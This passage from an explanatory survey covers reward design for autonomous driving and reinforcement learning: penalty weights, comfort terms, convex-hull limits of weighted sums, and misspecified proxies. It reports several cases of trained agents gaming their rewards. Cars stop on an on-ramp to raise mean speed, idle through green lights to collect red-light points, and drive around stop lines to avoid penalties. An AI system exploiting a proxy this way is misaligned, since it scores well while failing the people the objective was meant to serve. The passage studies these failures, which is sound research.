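Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it when a car brakes suddenly or stops with a jolt. A penalty on acceleration can't replace a penalty on jerk, because it can favour a stop with more jerk. Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s has 63 metres and 9 seconds to stop. It can brake at a constant 1.56 m/s², or it can build up to 2 m/s² over two seconds, hold that for five and ease off over the last two. The squared-acceleration penalty from the previous section is 21.8 for constant braking, the lowest possible for that time and distance, and 25.3 for the gradual stop. But if the brakes take a tenth of a second to reach 1.56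 m/s², constant braking produces a jerk of about 16 m/s³, compared with 1 m/s³ for the gradual stop.

Braking late can frighten people even when it is safe. Knox and colleagues describe the moment when passengers wonder whether the driver has noticed the need to slow down. In the earlier example, two cars approached a stop line at 14 m/s, one braking at 4 m/s² and the other at 1.5 m/s². The harder-braking car stays at full speed for 2.9 seconds after the other begins to brake, and it arrives 2.9 seconds sooner. A reward that counts only time and collisions therefore scores the frightening approach higher.

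A badly designed comfort term can make this worse. *LeTS-Drive* subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second the car spends accelerating or braking, no matter how hard. Under that rule, the harsh stop loses 3.5 points and the gentle one loses 9.3 because it takes longer. With a penalty on squared acceleration, the gentle stop would score better as long as the weight was above 0.083 per second of travel time. Even then, the penalty would measure only the braking, not the fear. Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers for ratings but point out that self-reports are biased and that a survey after every ride would be a nuisance.

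Delay to others matters most at a merge. Suppose a car saves 3 seconds by pulling into a tight gap instead of waiting for the next one. The driver behind slows from 30 to 20 m/s at 2 m/s² and then speeds back up at the same rate, which delays that driver by 1.7 seconds. If five more drivers do the same, the six lose 10 seconds in total. A reward without a term for their delay counts only the 3 seconds gained. Courtesy terms, which a later section covers, are one way to include the delay to others.

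### Weights at a crosswalk

Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Behavior-aware Control of Automated Vehicles at Crosswalks*, describe a controller with a short and fully specified cost function. At each time step, the controller predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, plans the car's acceleration over the next 5 seconds to minimise the cost, and carries out the start of the plan before planning again. The cost has four squared terms:

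- the distance from a target beyond the crosswalk at the end of the plan (weight 0.004)
- jerk (weight 8)
- acceleration (weight 0.02)
- the difference between the car's speed and the 16 m/s limit (weight 0.01)

None of these terms refers to the pedestrian. Instead, the controller draws a rectangle around every position the car or the pedestrian might occupy, and it rejects any plan in which the two rectangles overlap. Among the remaining plans, the reward is no higher for a wide margin than for a narrow one.

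The speed term also favors slowing down over stopping. Driving at 12 m/s for 4 seconds delays the car by one second, as does standing still for one second, but the squared speed differences add up to 64 for slowing and 256 for stopping. In one simulated crossing, the car began to slow at 7.9 seconds, before the pedestrian had stepped into the road. It began to accelerate at 11.0 seconds, before the pedestrian had cleared its lane, and drove past at 13.3 seconds. This is efficient under the cost function, but the pedestrian sees a car speeding up towards them while they are still in the road.

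The controller did better than a rule-based one that reacted only once a pedestrian started to cross. In simulations with 500 pedestrians each, it had no collisions and the rule-based controller had four. It also reached its destination in 9.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.1.

In a related study, *Automated Vehicle Behavior Design for Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues changed the weights. They kept the collision constraint and added a safety cost based on the distance to a pedestrian in the car's lane. They grouped the other terms into performance (target and speed) and comfort (acceleration and jerk), and ran 200 simulations for each of seven weightings, four of which are shown here.

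| Weights (safety / performance / comfort) | Closest distance to pedestrian | Time to destination | Average jerk | Runs without yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 / 0 | 7.34 m | 9.75 s | 0.08 m/s³ | 0% |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | 4.33 m | 7.46 s | 0.10 m/s³ | 5% |
| 0 / 0.05 / 0.95 | 5.20 m | 9.47 s | 0.04 m/s³ | 2% |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 6.21 m | 8.91 s | 0.09 m/s³ | 0% |

Moving nearly all the weight from performance to safety added 3 metres of distance and 2.3 seconds of travel time. The car yielded in every run under all four weightings that included a safety cost, but sometimes drove through ahead of the pedestrian under the three that did not. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that when a fast car is close to a pedestrian, accelerating past may be safer than trying to stop. Collisions occurred in at most about 1% of runs under any weighting, too few to rank the weightings. The simulated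 pedestrians came from a model based on people crossing a virtual street, so the distances are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size on a real road.

### Rewards published since the audit

The audited rewards all predate 2023, but their most basic fault remains in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Its reward gives 1.5 points per unit of progress, adds 10 for arrival and subtracts 5 for a collision. The arrival and collision values are the same as in the MetaDrive reward. If the unit is a metre, four metres of progress more than offsets the penalty for a collision.

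In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) cite the audit but fix a different part of the problem. They remove most of the shaping and give 100 points for completing the route, reduced while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. Crashing halfway therefore scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, so the reward fails the second check. Jaeger and colleagues say they keep the penalty small so that, early in training, it does not punish the car for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues had tried to answer this objection to a larger penalty.

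The *CaRL* reward failed the second check but produced a comparatively safe car. On a CARLA benchmark, the car's rate of collisions with pedestrians was 0.01, against 0.45 for *Roach*, an older planner with a heavily shaped reward. The rates for collisions with vehicles were 0.36 and 2.42. The two planners also differed in training method and amount of training data, so the lower collision rates cannot be attributed to the reward alone. The second check tests whether a car can learn from the reward when not to drive, but this result shows that it is a poor predictor of how often the car will crash.

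Jaeger and colleagues also found a loophole in how the *Roach* reward handles traffic lights. The reward gives points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car collects points for as long as the light stays red. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green phase until the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training but still approached green lights slowly, presumably because this made them more likely to catch the next red.

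*Plan-R1* (2025) multiplies its terms instead of adding them. Any safety violation sets the reward for a planned path to zero, while a safe path earns a weighted score that includes 2 for comfort and 1 for progress. A stationary car that breaks no rule keeps its comfort score, so it scores higher than one that crashes. But a crash can never score below zero, which limits how much risk the reward can rule out. With comfort and progress alone, parking scores 2, success scores 3 and a crash scores 0, so the indifference point, where driving and parking score the same on average, is two successes per crash. The reward's other two terms can raise that figure, but they would need weights in the thousands to match a careful driver's indifference point.

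Recent work on merging has begun to count the delay to other drivers. In *Z-Merge*, Ibork, Won and Das (2026) train cars to share the road with human drivers at a motorway on-ramp. Their reward has six terms, including the average speed of all traffic and the length of the queues on both the main road and the acceleration lane. A car can therefore no longer improve the traffic score by keeping others on the ramp without losing some reward. But the queue penalty grows with the logarithm of the queue length, and a squashing function then keeps each term between −1 and 1. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.76 for ten waiting cars and 0.86 for twenty, so the second ten add only 0.10.

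The safety term is harder to defend. A collision scores −1, the same as a lane change in its own term. Being less than 12 metres from a car in the target lane scores −12/D, where D is the distance in metres, so being 6 metres away scores −2, which is worse than a collision. Squashing narrows the difference but does not reverse it. The comfort term applies only to acceleration or braking above 2.6 m/s², and there is no term for jerk, so a car can go from accelerating at 2.6 m/s² to braking at 2.6 m/s² in a tenth of a second without any comfort penalty. The accelerations plotted by Ibork and colleagues show that the trained cars drove more smoothly than that.

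Ibork and colleagues say they chose the six weights empirically but do not report them, so readers cannot calculate an indifference point from the paper. The simulation results give some idea of the risk. When 60% of vehicles used *Z-Merge*, 93% of cars on the ramp merged successfully and 2.66% of the automated cars collided. On the 320-metre road segment, this is about one colliding car per 12 km driven, even if every car drove the full length. A comparison method that only adjusted the gaps between cars had a collision rate of 0.07%, but traffic moved at 9 m/s instead of 23 m/s and only 59% of merges succeeded.

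Other recent rewards follow the older pattern. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards progress and speed, penalises distance from the lane centre, and adds terms for arriving, crashing or leaving the road. The reward has no term for comfort or for delay to others, and its lane-centre term penalises a car for moving over to give a cyclist more room. These few papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each fault is now.

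Adding every missing term would create other problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that most driving rewards are still weighted sums, and warns that extra terms make the weights harder to tune and can give the algorithm conflicting signals. It is less clear how much the exact weights matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which sets a collision cost of 1.5 and weights of 0.9 on progress and 0.15 on comfort, found that varying the weights only slightly affected its benchmark results. Removing a term hurt the results more, especially when the term was progress. But a benchmark score combines many drives into one number, so it can stay almost the same while the car's approach to a particular pedestrian changes.

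## Why can a small change in a penalty weight switch the learned behaviour?

In a single encounter, a small change in a weight can replace one manoeuvre with another.

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can pass fast, pass slowly, or wait until the road widens. The side effect is the disturbance to the cyclist, on a scale from 0 for waiting to 1 for the fast pass. The cost is the time in seconds plus the penalty weight λ times the side effect.

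| Option | Time | Side effect | Cost at λ = 9 | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fast | 10 s | 1 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Pass slowly | 16 s | 0.5 | 20.5 | 21 | 21.5 |
| Wait | 20 s | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The optimal policy switches from passing fast to waiting as λ rises past 10. The slow pass is never optimal, because it has a lower cost than the fast pass only if λ is above 12, and a lower cost than waiting only if λ is below 8.

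### Which options a weighted sum can select

The slow pass is a reasonable compromise. It is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option improves on its time or its side effect without being worse on the other. A plot of the options, with the side effect on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, shows why no weight selects it. Options with equal cost lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Lower parallel lines have lower cost, so the optimal option is the one on the lowest line.

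On the straight line from waiting to the fast pass, a side effect of 0.5 corresponds to 15 seconds. The slow pass has that side effect but takes 16 seconds, so it lies above the line, and for any penalty weight λ, either waiting or the fast pass has a lower weighted sum of time and side effect. Only points on the lower edge of the convex hull, the shape a string would make if pulled tight around all the points, can minimise such a sum. If the slow pass took 14 seconds, it would be on that edge and would be optimal for λ between 8 and 12.

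*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same problem in mining. One policy sends the equipment to a site with only the first of two minerals, another to a site with only the second, and a third to a site with both. If the mixed site has less of each, the convex hull may contain only the two specialised policies, even though only the third produces both minerals.

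Trying more weights does not help find solutions off the hull. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with several objectives, trained agents in discrete environments with 11 weightings and still missed such solutions. An algorithm that keeps a set of Pareto-optimal outcomes instead of a single weighted total found most of them. The weighted method also lost some solutions it had found earlier in training, so the shape of the trade-off explains only part of the shortfall.

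### A limit on each pass and a limit on the average

A designer who wants the slow pass can replace the penalty with a limit. If the side effect must not exceed 0.5 in any encounter, the car can only pass slowly or wait, and passing slowly is four seconds quicker.

A limit on the average side effect gives a different result. A car that passes fast half the time and waits the other half has an average side effect of 0.5 and an average time of 15 seconds, one second less than if it always passed slowly. The mixture is therefore optimal under the limit, even though half the cyclists get the full disturbance. This matters because many of the algorithms that enforce limits (covered in a later section) limit an average.

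Mixing also explains why some theoretical results appear to contradict the cyclist example. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose actions at random. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a similar result. But if the car may choose at random, the slow pass is no longer Pareto-optimal, because the mixture has the same average side effect and takes less time. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that some weight will select the slow pass.

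The weight also can't set how often the car should wait. At λ = 10, every mixture of fast passes and waits has a cost of exactly 20. At any other weight, the car should either always pass fast or always wait.

Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which penalising a quantity gives the same solution as limiting it. That weight is 10 when the limit applies to the average, although the designer still has to choose among the tied mixtures. No such weight exists for a limit on each encounter.

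### Why quadratic costs change behaviour gradually

With the quadratic cost in the stop-line example, changing a weight changes the approach gradually. Even the overshoot shrinks gradually, reaching zero at a threshold value of p.

A car that can pass the cyclist at any speed, instead of choosing among three options, also switches abruptly. Suppose the fast pass takes 4 seconds to pull out and return and 6 seconds to draw past the cyclist. If the car draws past at a fraction s of the fast pass's speed relative to the cyclist, the pass takes 4 + 6/s seconds. Suppose also that the disturbance is proportional to the relative speed, so that the side effect is s. Halving the relative speed then gives the slow pass from the first table, which takes 16 seconds and has a side effect of 0.5.

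The cost of a pass is 4 + 6/s + λs. For λ above 6, the best relative speed is s = √(6/λ), unless waiting costs less.

| λ | Optimal policy | Time | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pass at full relative speed | 10.0 s | 1 |
| 8 | Pass at 87% | 10.9 s | 0.87 |
| 10 | Pass at 77% | 11.7 s | 0.77 |
| 10.6 | Pass at 75% | 12.0 s | 0.75 |
| 10.7 | Wait | 20.0 s | 0 |

As the weight rises from 6 to about 10.6, the car passes more gently. A further increase of less than 1% makes it wait instead. The car never passes at less than 75% of the full relative speed, because any weight high enough to justify such a slow pass also makes waiting give a lower value of the cost function. The trade-off among passes is smooth, but waiting is a separate option, and the convex hull runs straight from the slowest pass the car chooses to waiting.

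A quadratic cost has no such gap when position and speed depend linearly on acceleration. If the car can follow two different acceleration plans, it can also follow their average, which costs less than the average of their two costs. Two distant plans therefore cannot tie for the optimum, because their average would cost less than either. This argument fails around other road users, because averaging a path that passes the cyclist with one that stays behind can produce a path that hits the cyclist.

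### Penalty sweeps in SafeLife

SafeLife is a set of tasks in a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. An agent has to complete a task without disturbing unrelated patterns. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, reports the results of training agents with different values of λ, the weight of the penalty for side effects.

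In the pattern-removal task, changing the penalty weight λ made little difference while λ was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, but side effects fell to nearly zero only at higher values of λ. Between these two drops, both performance and safety were poor.

An exact optimum would not behave this way. Let policy A be optimal at λ₁ and policy B at a higher weight λ₂. Write T for the loss in task performance and S for the side effect. Since A is at least as good as B at λ₁, and B is at least as good as A at λ₂,

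T_A + λ₁S_A ≤ T_B + λ₁S_B and T_B + λ₂S_B ≤ T_A + λ₂S_A

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S_B − S_A) ≤ 0, so raising the weight cannot increase the side effect. The second inequality also gives T_B − T_A ≤ λ₂(S_A − S_B), so an optimal policy gives up performance only if its side effect falls. The agents in the middle of the sweep gave up performance without reducing their side effects. If the reported side effects match the quantity penalised in training, those agents were not optimal, and their poor results are partly due to the training.

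Pattern creation was harder, because green patterns obstruct the squares that the agent has to fill. The agents could get a fairly high reward or low side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases combined the results into one score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, and so did worse than an agent that took no action. This result depends partly on the factor of 200 applied to side effects. An agent that earned half the full reward and used all 1,000 steps would score below zero if its side effects exceeded 0.19. With a factor of 100, that threshold would be 0.375. Someone who cared less about the green patterns might prefer some of the trained agents to the idle one.

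In a navigation task, the agent could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow patterns that soon recovered when disturbed. Larger penalties tended to reduce the side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and no value of the penalty weight λ reliably taught the agent to take the yellow route. Weights & Biases also varied the discount factor, which had only a weak effect on the score.

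Abrupt changes in behaviour are probably easier to produce in a grid world than on a road. An agent that walks next to a fragile pattern usually makes it collapse or spread out of control, whereas a car can adjust gradually, for example by leaving a cyclist ten centimetres more room.

### Raising a collision penalty in a continuous task

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested a larger penalty on a simulated robot arm that moves continuously. The arm had to reach a target without touching two pillars, which drifted slightly around fixed positions. The policy could not observe the pillars' size or current position, so it could learn about them only from the reward.

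With an ordinary collision penalty, the arm's minimum clearance was 9.6 mm. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Hao then added a cost for being within 80 mm of a pillar:

Φ = ((80 − d)/80)²

where d is the clearance in millimetres. This raised the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer.

Like the MetaDrive reward, a collision penalty of any size scores all clearances above zero the same, so the larger penalty gave the arm no direct reason to keep further away.

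The wider margin helped when Hao tested the arm, which had trained on pillars with a 30 mm radius, on thicker ones. With radii up to 55 mm, the policies trained with the distance cost reached the target safely more than 88% of the time. Without that cost, the success rate at 55 mm was below 10%. The policy still could not detect the thicker pillars, so its margin was a fixed buffer that happened to be wide enough. In this one simulated task, the form of the cost clearly mattered more than its weight.

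### The units of λ

In the cyclist example, λ is the number of seconds the car should give up to avoid one full disturbance. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ generally has to convert the units of the penalty into those of the task reward.

Suppose the designer measures the side effect as how far the car's clearance falls short of 1.5 metres, and the fast pass leaves 1 metre. The shortfall is 0.5 if the program uses metres and 50 if it uses centimetres. The car switches from passing fast to waiting at λ = 20 with metres and at λ = 0.2 with centimetres. At λ = 1, the car therefore passes fast if the program uses metres and waits if it uses centimetres.

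Changing the length of a time step can have the same effect. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) subtract up to 0.01 points for each 0.1-second time step in which a car accelerates or brakes harder than 3 m/s². A car that brakes this hard for three seconds loses up to 0.3 points, more than the 0.25 points it gains for reaching a waypoint. With the same weight and 0.3-second time steps, it would lose at most 0.1 points. A one-time collision penalty would stay the same, so an engineer who copied both weights into a simulator with the longer time step would make comfort a third as important relative to safety.

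The weight at which behaviour switches also depends on the situation. If the wait behind the cyclist is 30 seconds instead of 20, the slow pass is optimal for λ between 12 and 28. At λ = 11, the car waits when the delay is 20 seconds but passes fast when it is 30. A limit of 0.5 on the side effect gives the slow pass in both situations, which no single weight does.

### Searching for a useful weight

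Designers usually find λ by trial and error. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a system that maximises u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ has the same role as λ. The obvious way to set μ is to start with a value so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful.

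Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe. The designer could take a million steps without seeing any action, and the next step could skip the useful range and produce dangerous behaviour. The designer doesn't know how wide the useful range is, so they don't know how small the steps need to be. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection to any fixed step size.

For example, suppose the slow pass takes 14.9 seconds, which puts it just inside the hull's lower edge. It is then optimal only for λ between 9.8 and 10.2. A designer who lowers λ from 20.5 in steps of 1 will see the car wait at λ = 10.5 and pass fast at λ = 9.5, but will never see the slow pass.

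Lindner and colleagues say that other common tuning methods have the same problem. A designer who can calculate exact optima can avoid it by finding the optimum at the weight where the fast pass and the wait have equal cost, λ = (20 − 10)/(1 − 0) = 10. Both cost 20 at that weight, so the 14.9-second pass, which costs 19.9, is optimal. If no option costs less than 20 there, as with the original 16-second pass, no weight will select an option between the fast pass and the wait.

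This method is less reliable for trained policies, which only approximate the optimum. At λ = 9.9, the cost function assigns 19.9 to passing fast and 20 to waiting, so a small training error can determine which behaviour the car learns. The designer also has to find out what the system does when the weight is too low. That is acceptable in a driving simulator, but Armstrong and Levinstein are concerned with very powerful systems, for which a single unsafe trial could be disastrous.

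There may also be no useful range of weights. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a system whose every action has large consequences, if only because people learn that it acted and respond. Such a system must either do nothing or have a large impact.

In another example, from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The reaction that produces the least waste may produce mostly toxic waste, while another produces only harmless gases. The system shuts the plant down if the penalty weight λ is high and risks toxic releases if it is lower, because the penalty does not distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste.

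### Policies that take the weights as an input

Training a new policy for every value of λ takes a lot of compute. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by giving the policy randomly drawn weights as an input, a method that Rowe and colleagues later adopted. The policy learned through self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, where it controlled all the moving road users. Each road user could observe its own weights but not the others', so the policy had to learn to drive among both cautious and reckless road users.

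A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Lowering the red-light weight then made the policy more likely to run red lights, without further training. With weights that prioritised safety for every road user, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. These results are all from simulation, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say claims about real roads would require further work.

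They also had to prevent long red lights from causing a switch in behaviour. Discounting reduces the reward for reaching the goal the longer a car waits, so if the wait is long enough, running the light becomes worth the penalty. They limited red lights to 10 seconds in training so that cars with a high red-light weight never had a reason to run them. They report that the policy also handled the much longer red lights in some benchmarks. They attribute this to the policy being reactive, meaning that it had learned to respond to a red light without calculating whether the wait was worthwhile.

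Sisask and colleagues used the same approach to train cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and measured how behaviour varied with the weights. The penalty weight for hitting the road's edge ranged from 0 to 1. Cars with low weights left the road more often, but above about 0.25, raising the weight further made no visible difference. The weight for collisions had a similar range, and 49% of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, though only about 19% of pairs would include such a car if the two cars' weights were independent.

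The size of the rewards may explain why the effect occurs mainly at low weights. A collision at speed v subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) points, where C is the collision weight. At 10 m/s and C = 0.1, this is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint. A collision ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5. Below that, the car can hit another car and keep collecting points.

These are averages over many encounters, so they can change smoothly even when the car's behaviour in each encounter changes abruptly. Suppose the car meets many cyclists, with the time it would have to wait behind them spread evenly between 14 and 22 seconds. The car then switches from passing fast to waiting at a different weight for each cyclist, between 4 and 12. As λ rises through this range, the share of fast passes falls steadily from 100% to zero, although the car never passes any cyclist more gently.

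Giving the policy the weights as inputs lets a designer test many values of λ after one training run, but the slow pass is still not optimal at any of them. Neural networks often respond similarly to similar inputs, so when λ is close to 10 the network might produce something between passing and waiting. That could just as well be a car that pulls out and then hesitates.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes the approach as highly effective but says it requires a very large amount of training. The designer must still choose the range and distribution of weights used in training, which replaces one tuning problem with another. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses the adjustable weights to correct mistakes. When a trained policy fails in simulation, the method returns to an earlier moment and tries again with different driving styles.

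Changing a weight can't correct a term that measures the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy with the highest weights used in training, including the highest penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. They examined 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator. About 84% occurred because CARLA counts violations differently from their simulator. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. Their reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians, so the designer had no weight for yielding to raise. The car stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk.

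## Why can behaviour change with more training or a larger model?

Cars trained on the same cost function can drive differently because, in practice, training stops short of the optimal policy. A larger network, a longer training run or finer control often brings the policy closer to the optimum. This improves the score, but the effects that the cost function leaves out may get better or worse.

### The on-ramp experiment

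Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by simulating cars joining a busy road from an on-ramp. Most cars in the traffic simulator, Flow, follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A neural network controlled the automated cars. It received the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it could set each automated car's acceleration to any value within a range.

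The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration. The network was trained on a proxy objective that replaced commute time with mean speed. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network. Depending on the task, the largest networks in their study had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp and never let them merge. Mean speed went up, but the average commute also got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The change happened abruptly at a certain network size, and Pan and colleagues call this abrupt change a phase transition.

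### Why a stopped car raises the mean speed

Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the main road at 20 m/s and one automated car is on the ramp. If it merges at 15 m/s, the drivers behind have to brake, and the 20 cars average 18 m/s. The mean speed of all 21 cars is

(20 × 18 + 15)/21 = 17.9 m/s

If the automated car stops on the ramp instead, the others keep their speed:

(20 × 20 + 0)/21 = 19.0 m/s

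Stopping lowers the sum of the speeds by 15 m/s, while merging lowers it by 2 m/s for every car on the main road, so stopping gives the higher mean when the main road has at least eight cars. With fewer cars, the same proxy would give a higher score to merging.

Merging is better when judged by total commute time instead of speed. Over a 500-metre stretch, the 21 cars take a total of 589 seconds if the automated car merges. If it stops, the other 20 take only 500 seconds in total, so the total for all 21 is higher once the automated car's own trip takes more than 89 seconds. A stopped car lowers the sum of the speeds by at most the speed it would have had, but its travel time grows for as long as it stands there.

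In this example, stopping is the optimal policy for the proxy, so by the oracle test from the first section, the fault lies in the cost function. A small network that merges is worse at maximising mean speed, and it gets its passengers home because its training did not reach the optimal policy.

It is less clear why a network had to be large to learn this. A network needs very few parameters to command a car to brake, so the small networks could presumably have represented the policy. Size probably changed which policy training found. Pan and colleagues caution that larger networks are not always more capable, so they also varied other things.

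### Three kinds of faulty proxy

The on-ramp experiment used one of nine faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues designed for four simulated tasks: traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, the Atari game *Riverraid* and insulin treatment for diabetes. They sort the faults into three kinds. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives one of them the wrong weight. A proxy with an ontological fault measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a fault of scope measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

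These were the four traffic proxies:

| Fault | Proxy | Did the true objective get worse? | Sudden switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Misweighted | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong measure | Mean speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Too narrow | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies made the true objective worse as the network grew, four of them suddenly. Three of these sudden changes were in traffic, and the fourth came from a COVID policy that ignored the political consequences of restrictions. The other four proxies did not make the true objective worse. In one Atari task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, so they also scored more points in the game.

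The number of failures depends on what the researchers treated as the true objective. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true objective was the patient's expected expense, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. A patient with good insurance might still prefer the larger network for its lower risk.

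Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true objective does not reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two from 30 simulated runs of each policy. It was negative for mean speed on the on-ramp, so the check would have worked there. In most of the other harmful cases, it was clearly positive, even for fully trained policies. The correlation covers only the runs a policy already produces, so it cannot reveal the problem before the policy has learned to exploit the proxy.

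### Finer control, longer training and detection

Pan and colleagues varied three things besides network size, but in traffic they varied only one of them, how finely the car's acceleration could be set. They rounded the network's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step ε. With a step of 1 m/s², for instance, a car can accelerate at 1 or 2 m/s² but not at 1.4. As the steps became finer, the proxy score stayed about the same while performance on the true objective got worse.

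The researchers tested longer training only in the Atari game, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The proxy and the true objective both improved at first, but then the true objective declined while the proxy kept rising. They tested better sensors only in the COVID task, where more infection testing slightly worsened the true objective. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that a merging car would stop merging if it trained for longer.

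A sudden switch is hard to foresee because smaller networks show no sign of it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true objective, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network that people had checked. For the on-ramp proxy, they tested 23 policies, 7 of them bad. Two detectors that averaged the differences over a drive ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 71% of the time, but only 57% when the proxy measured speed only near the merge.

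### Weights tuned on a half-trained policy

Designers who tune reward weights by trial and error usually judge them after a short training run. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train for longer once they have settled on a reward, though they have no measurements of this. The longer training would matter because a crash penalty that is right for a poor driver is wrong for a good one.

Suppose a policy scores 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −C for crashing. A half-trained policy that crashes on one drive in ten averages 9 − 0.1C per drive, so driving scores better than parking only if C is below 90. At one crash in a hundred drives, the limit is 990, and at one in a thousand it is 9,990.

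The designer picks C = 80, sees the car drive, and trains it for longer. The car can now choose between a careful style that crashes once in a thousand drives and a hurried style that crashes once in a hundred but earns an extra point for arriving early. Their average scores are

careful: 0.999 × 10 − 0.001C

hurried: 0.99 × 11 − 0.01C

The careful style scores higher only if the penalty C is above 100. With C = 80, the trained car hurries and crashes ten times as often as it would with the careful style. No fixed penalty works for both stages, because the half-trained car needs C below 90 and the trained car needs it above 100. The designer could not have seen the problem during tuning, because the car could not yet drive in either style.

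Raising the penalty during training avoids the conflict if the car improves fast enough. *MILER* does this on a fixed schedule and initially accepts a less precise stop at the goal. If the car still crashed too often when the penalties reached full strength, parking would again score higher than driving.

Knox and colleagues point out that trial and error also biases comparisons between learning algorithms, since a reward tuned with one algorithm will tend to suit that algorithm. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled study that imitated how experts normally design rewards. They found evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward suits the set-up in which the designer tuned it and may work badly elsewhere. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in each situation, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward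 over time. The *Roach* reward has this flaw at traffic lights. It gives points for standing still at a red light, which is correct at every moment, but the points add up to enough that the car gains by waiting for a red light.

Language models now do some of this tuning, often with equally short trials. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions, trains a policy on each and revises the best. In one example, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button, and the program trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, so the method kept the best reward and discarded the others. This selects rewards that are quick to learn from. A discarded reward might have led to better behaviour after ten million steps, but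 the trials were too short to show it.

### When the car will not move

A stationary car can be the result of successful or failed training, depending on the reward. *DriveMind* (2025), a study of driving rewards, describes comparison methods whose only reward is a penalty for collisions. One of them converged to a speed near zero. Staying still scores well under this reward because a stationary car rarely hits anything, so more training would not make the car drive.

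In other cases, parking is only a local optimum. Driving well would score higher, but every small change from parking lowers the score. Suppose a reward gives up to one point per time step for each of lane position, heading and speed. Over 30 seconds, or 300 steps, a car parked neatly in its lane scores 600 points, and a car that drives well scores 900. A car that has learned to accelerate but not to steer might leave the road after 5 seconds, which ends the drive with at most 150 points. To get from 600 to 900, the policy has to pass through a stage where it scores much lower.

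Jaeger and colleagues encountered this problem when they scaled up training in the CARLA simulator. They compared the many-term *Roach* reward with their own *CaRL* reward, which is based on the share of the route completed. They also changed the mini-batch size, which is the number of time steps the algorithm averages over for each network update. The table gives the driving score, averaged over five training runs. This score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction.

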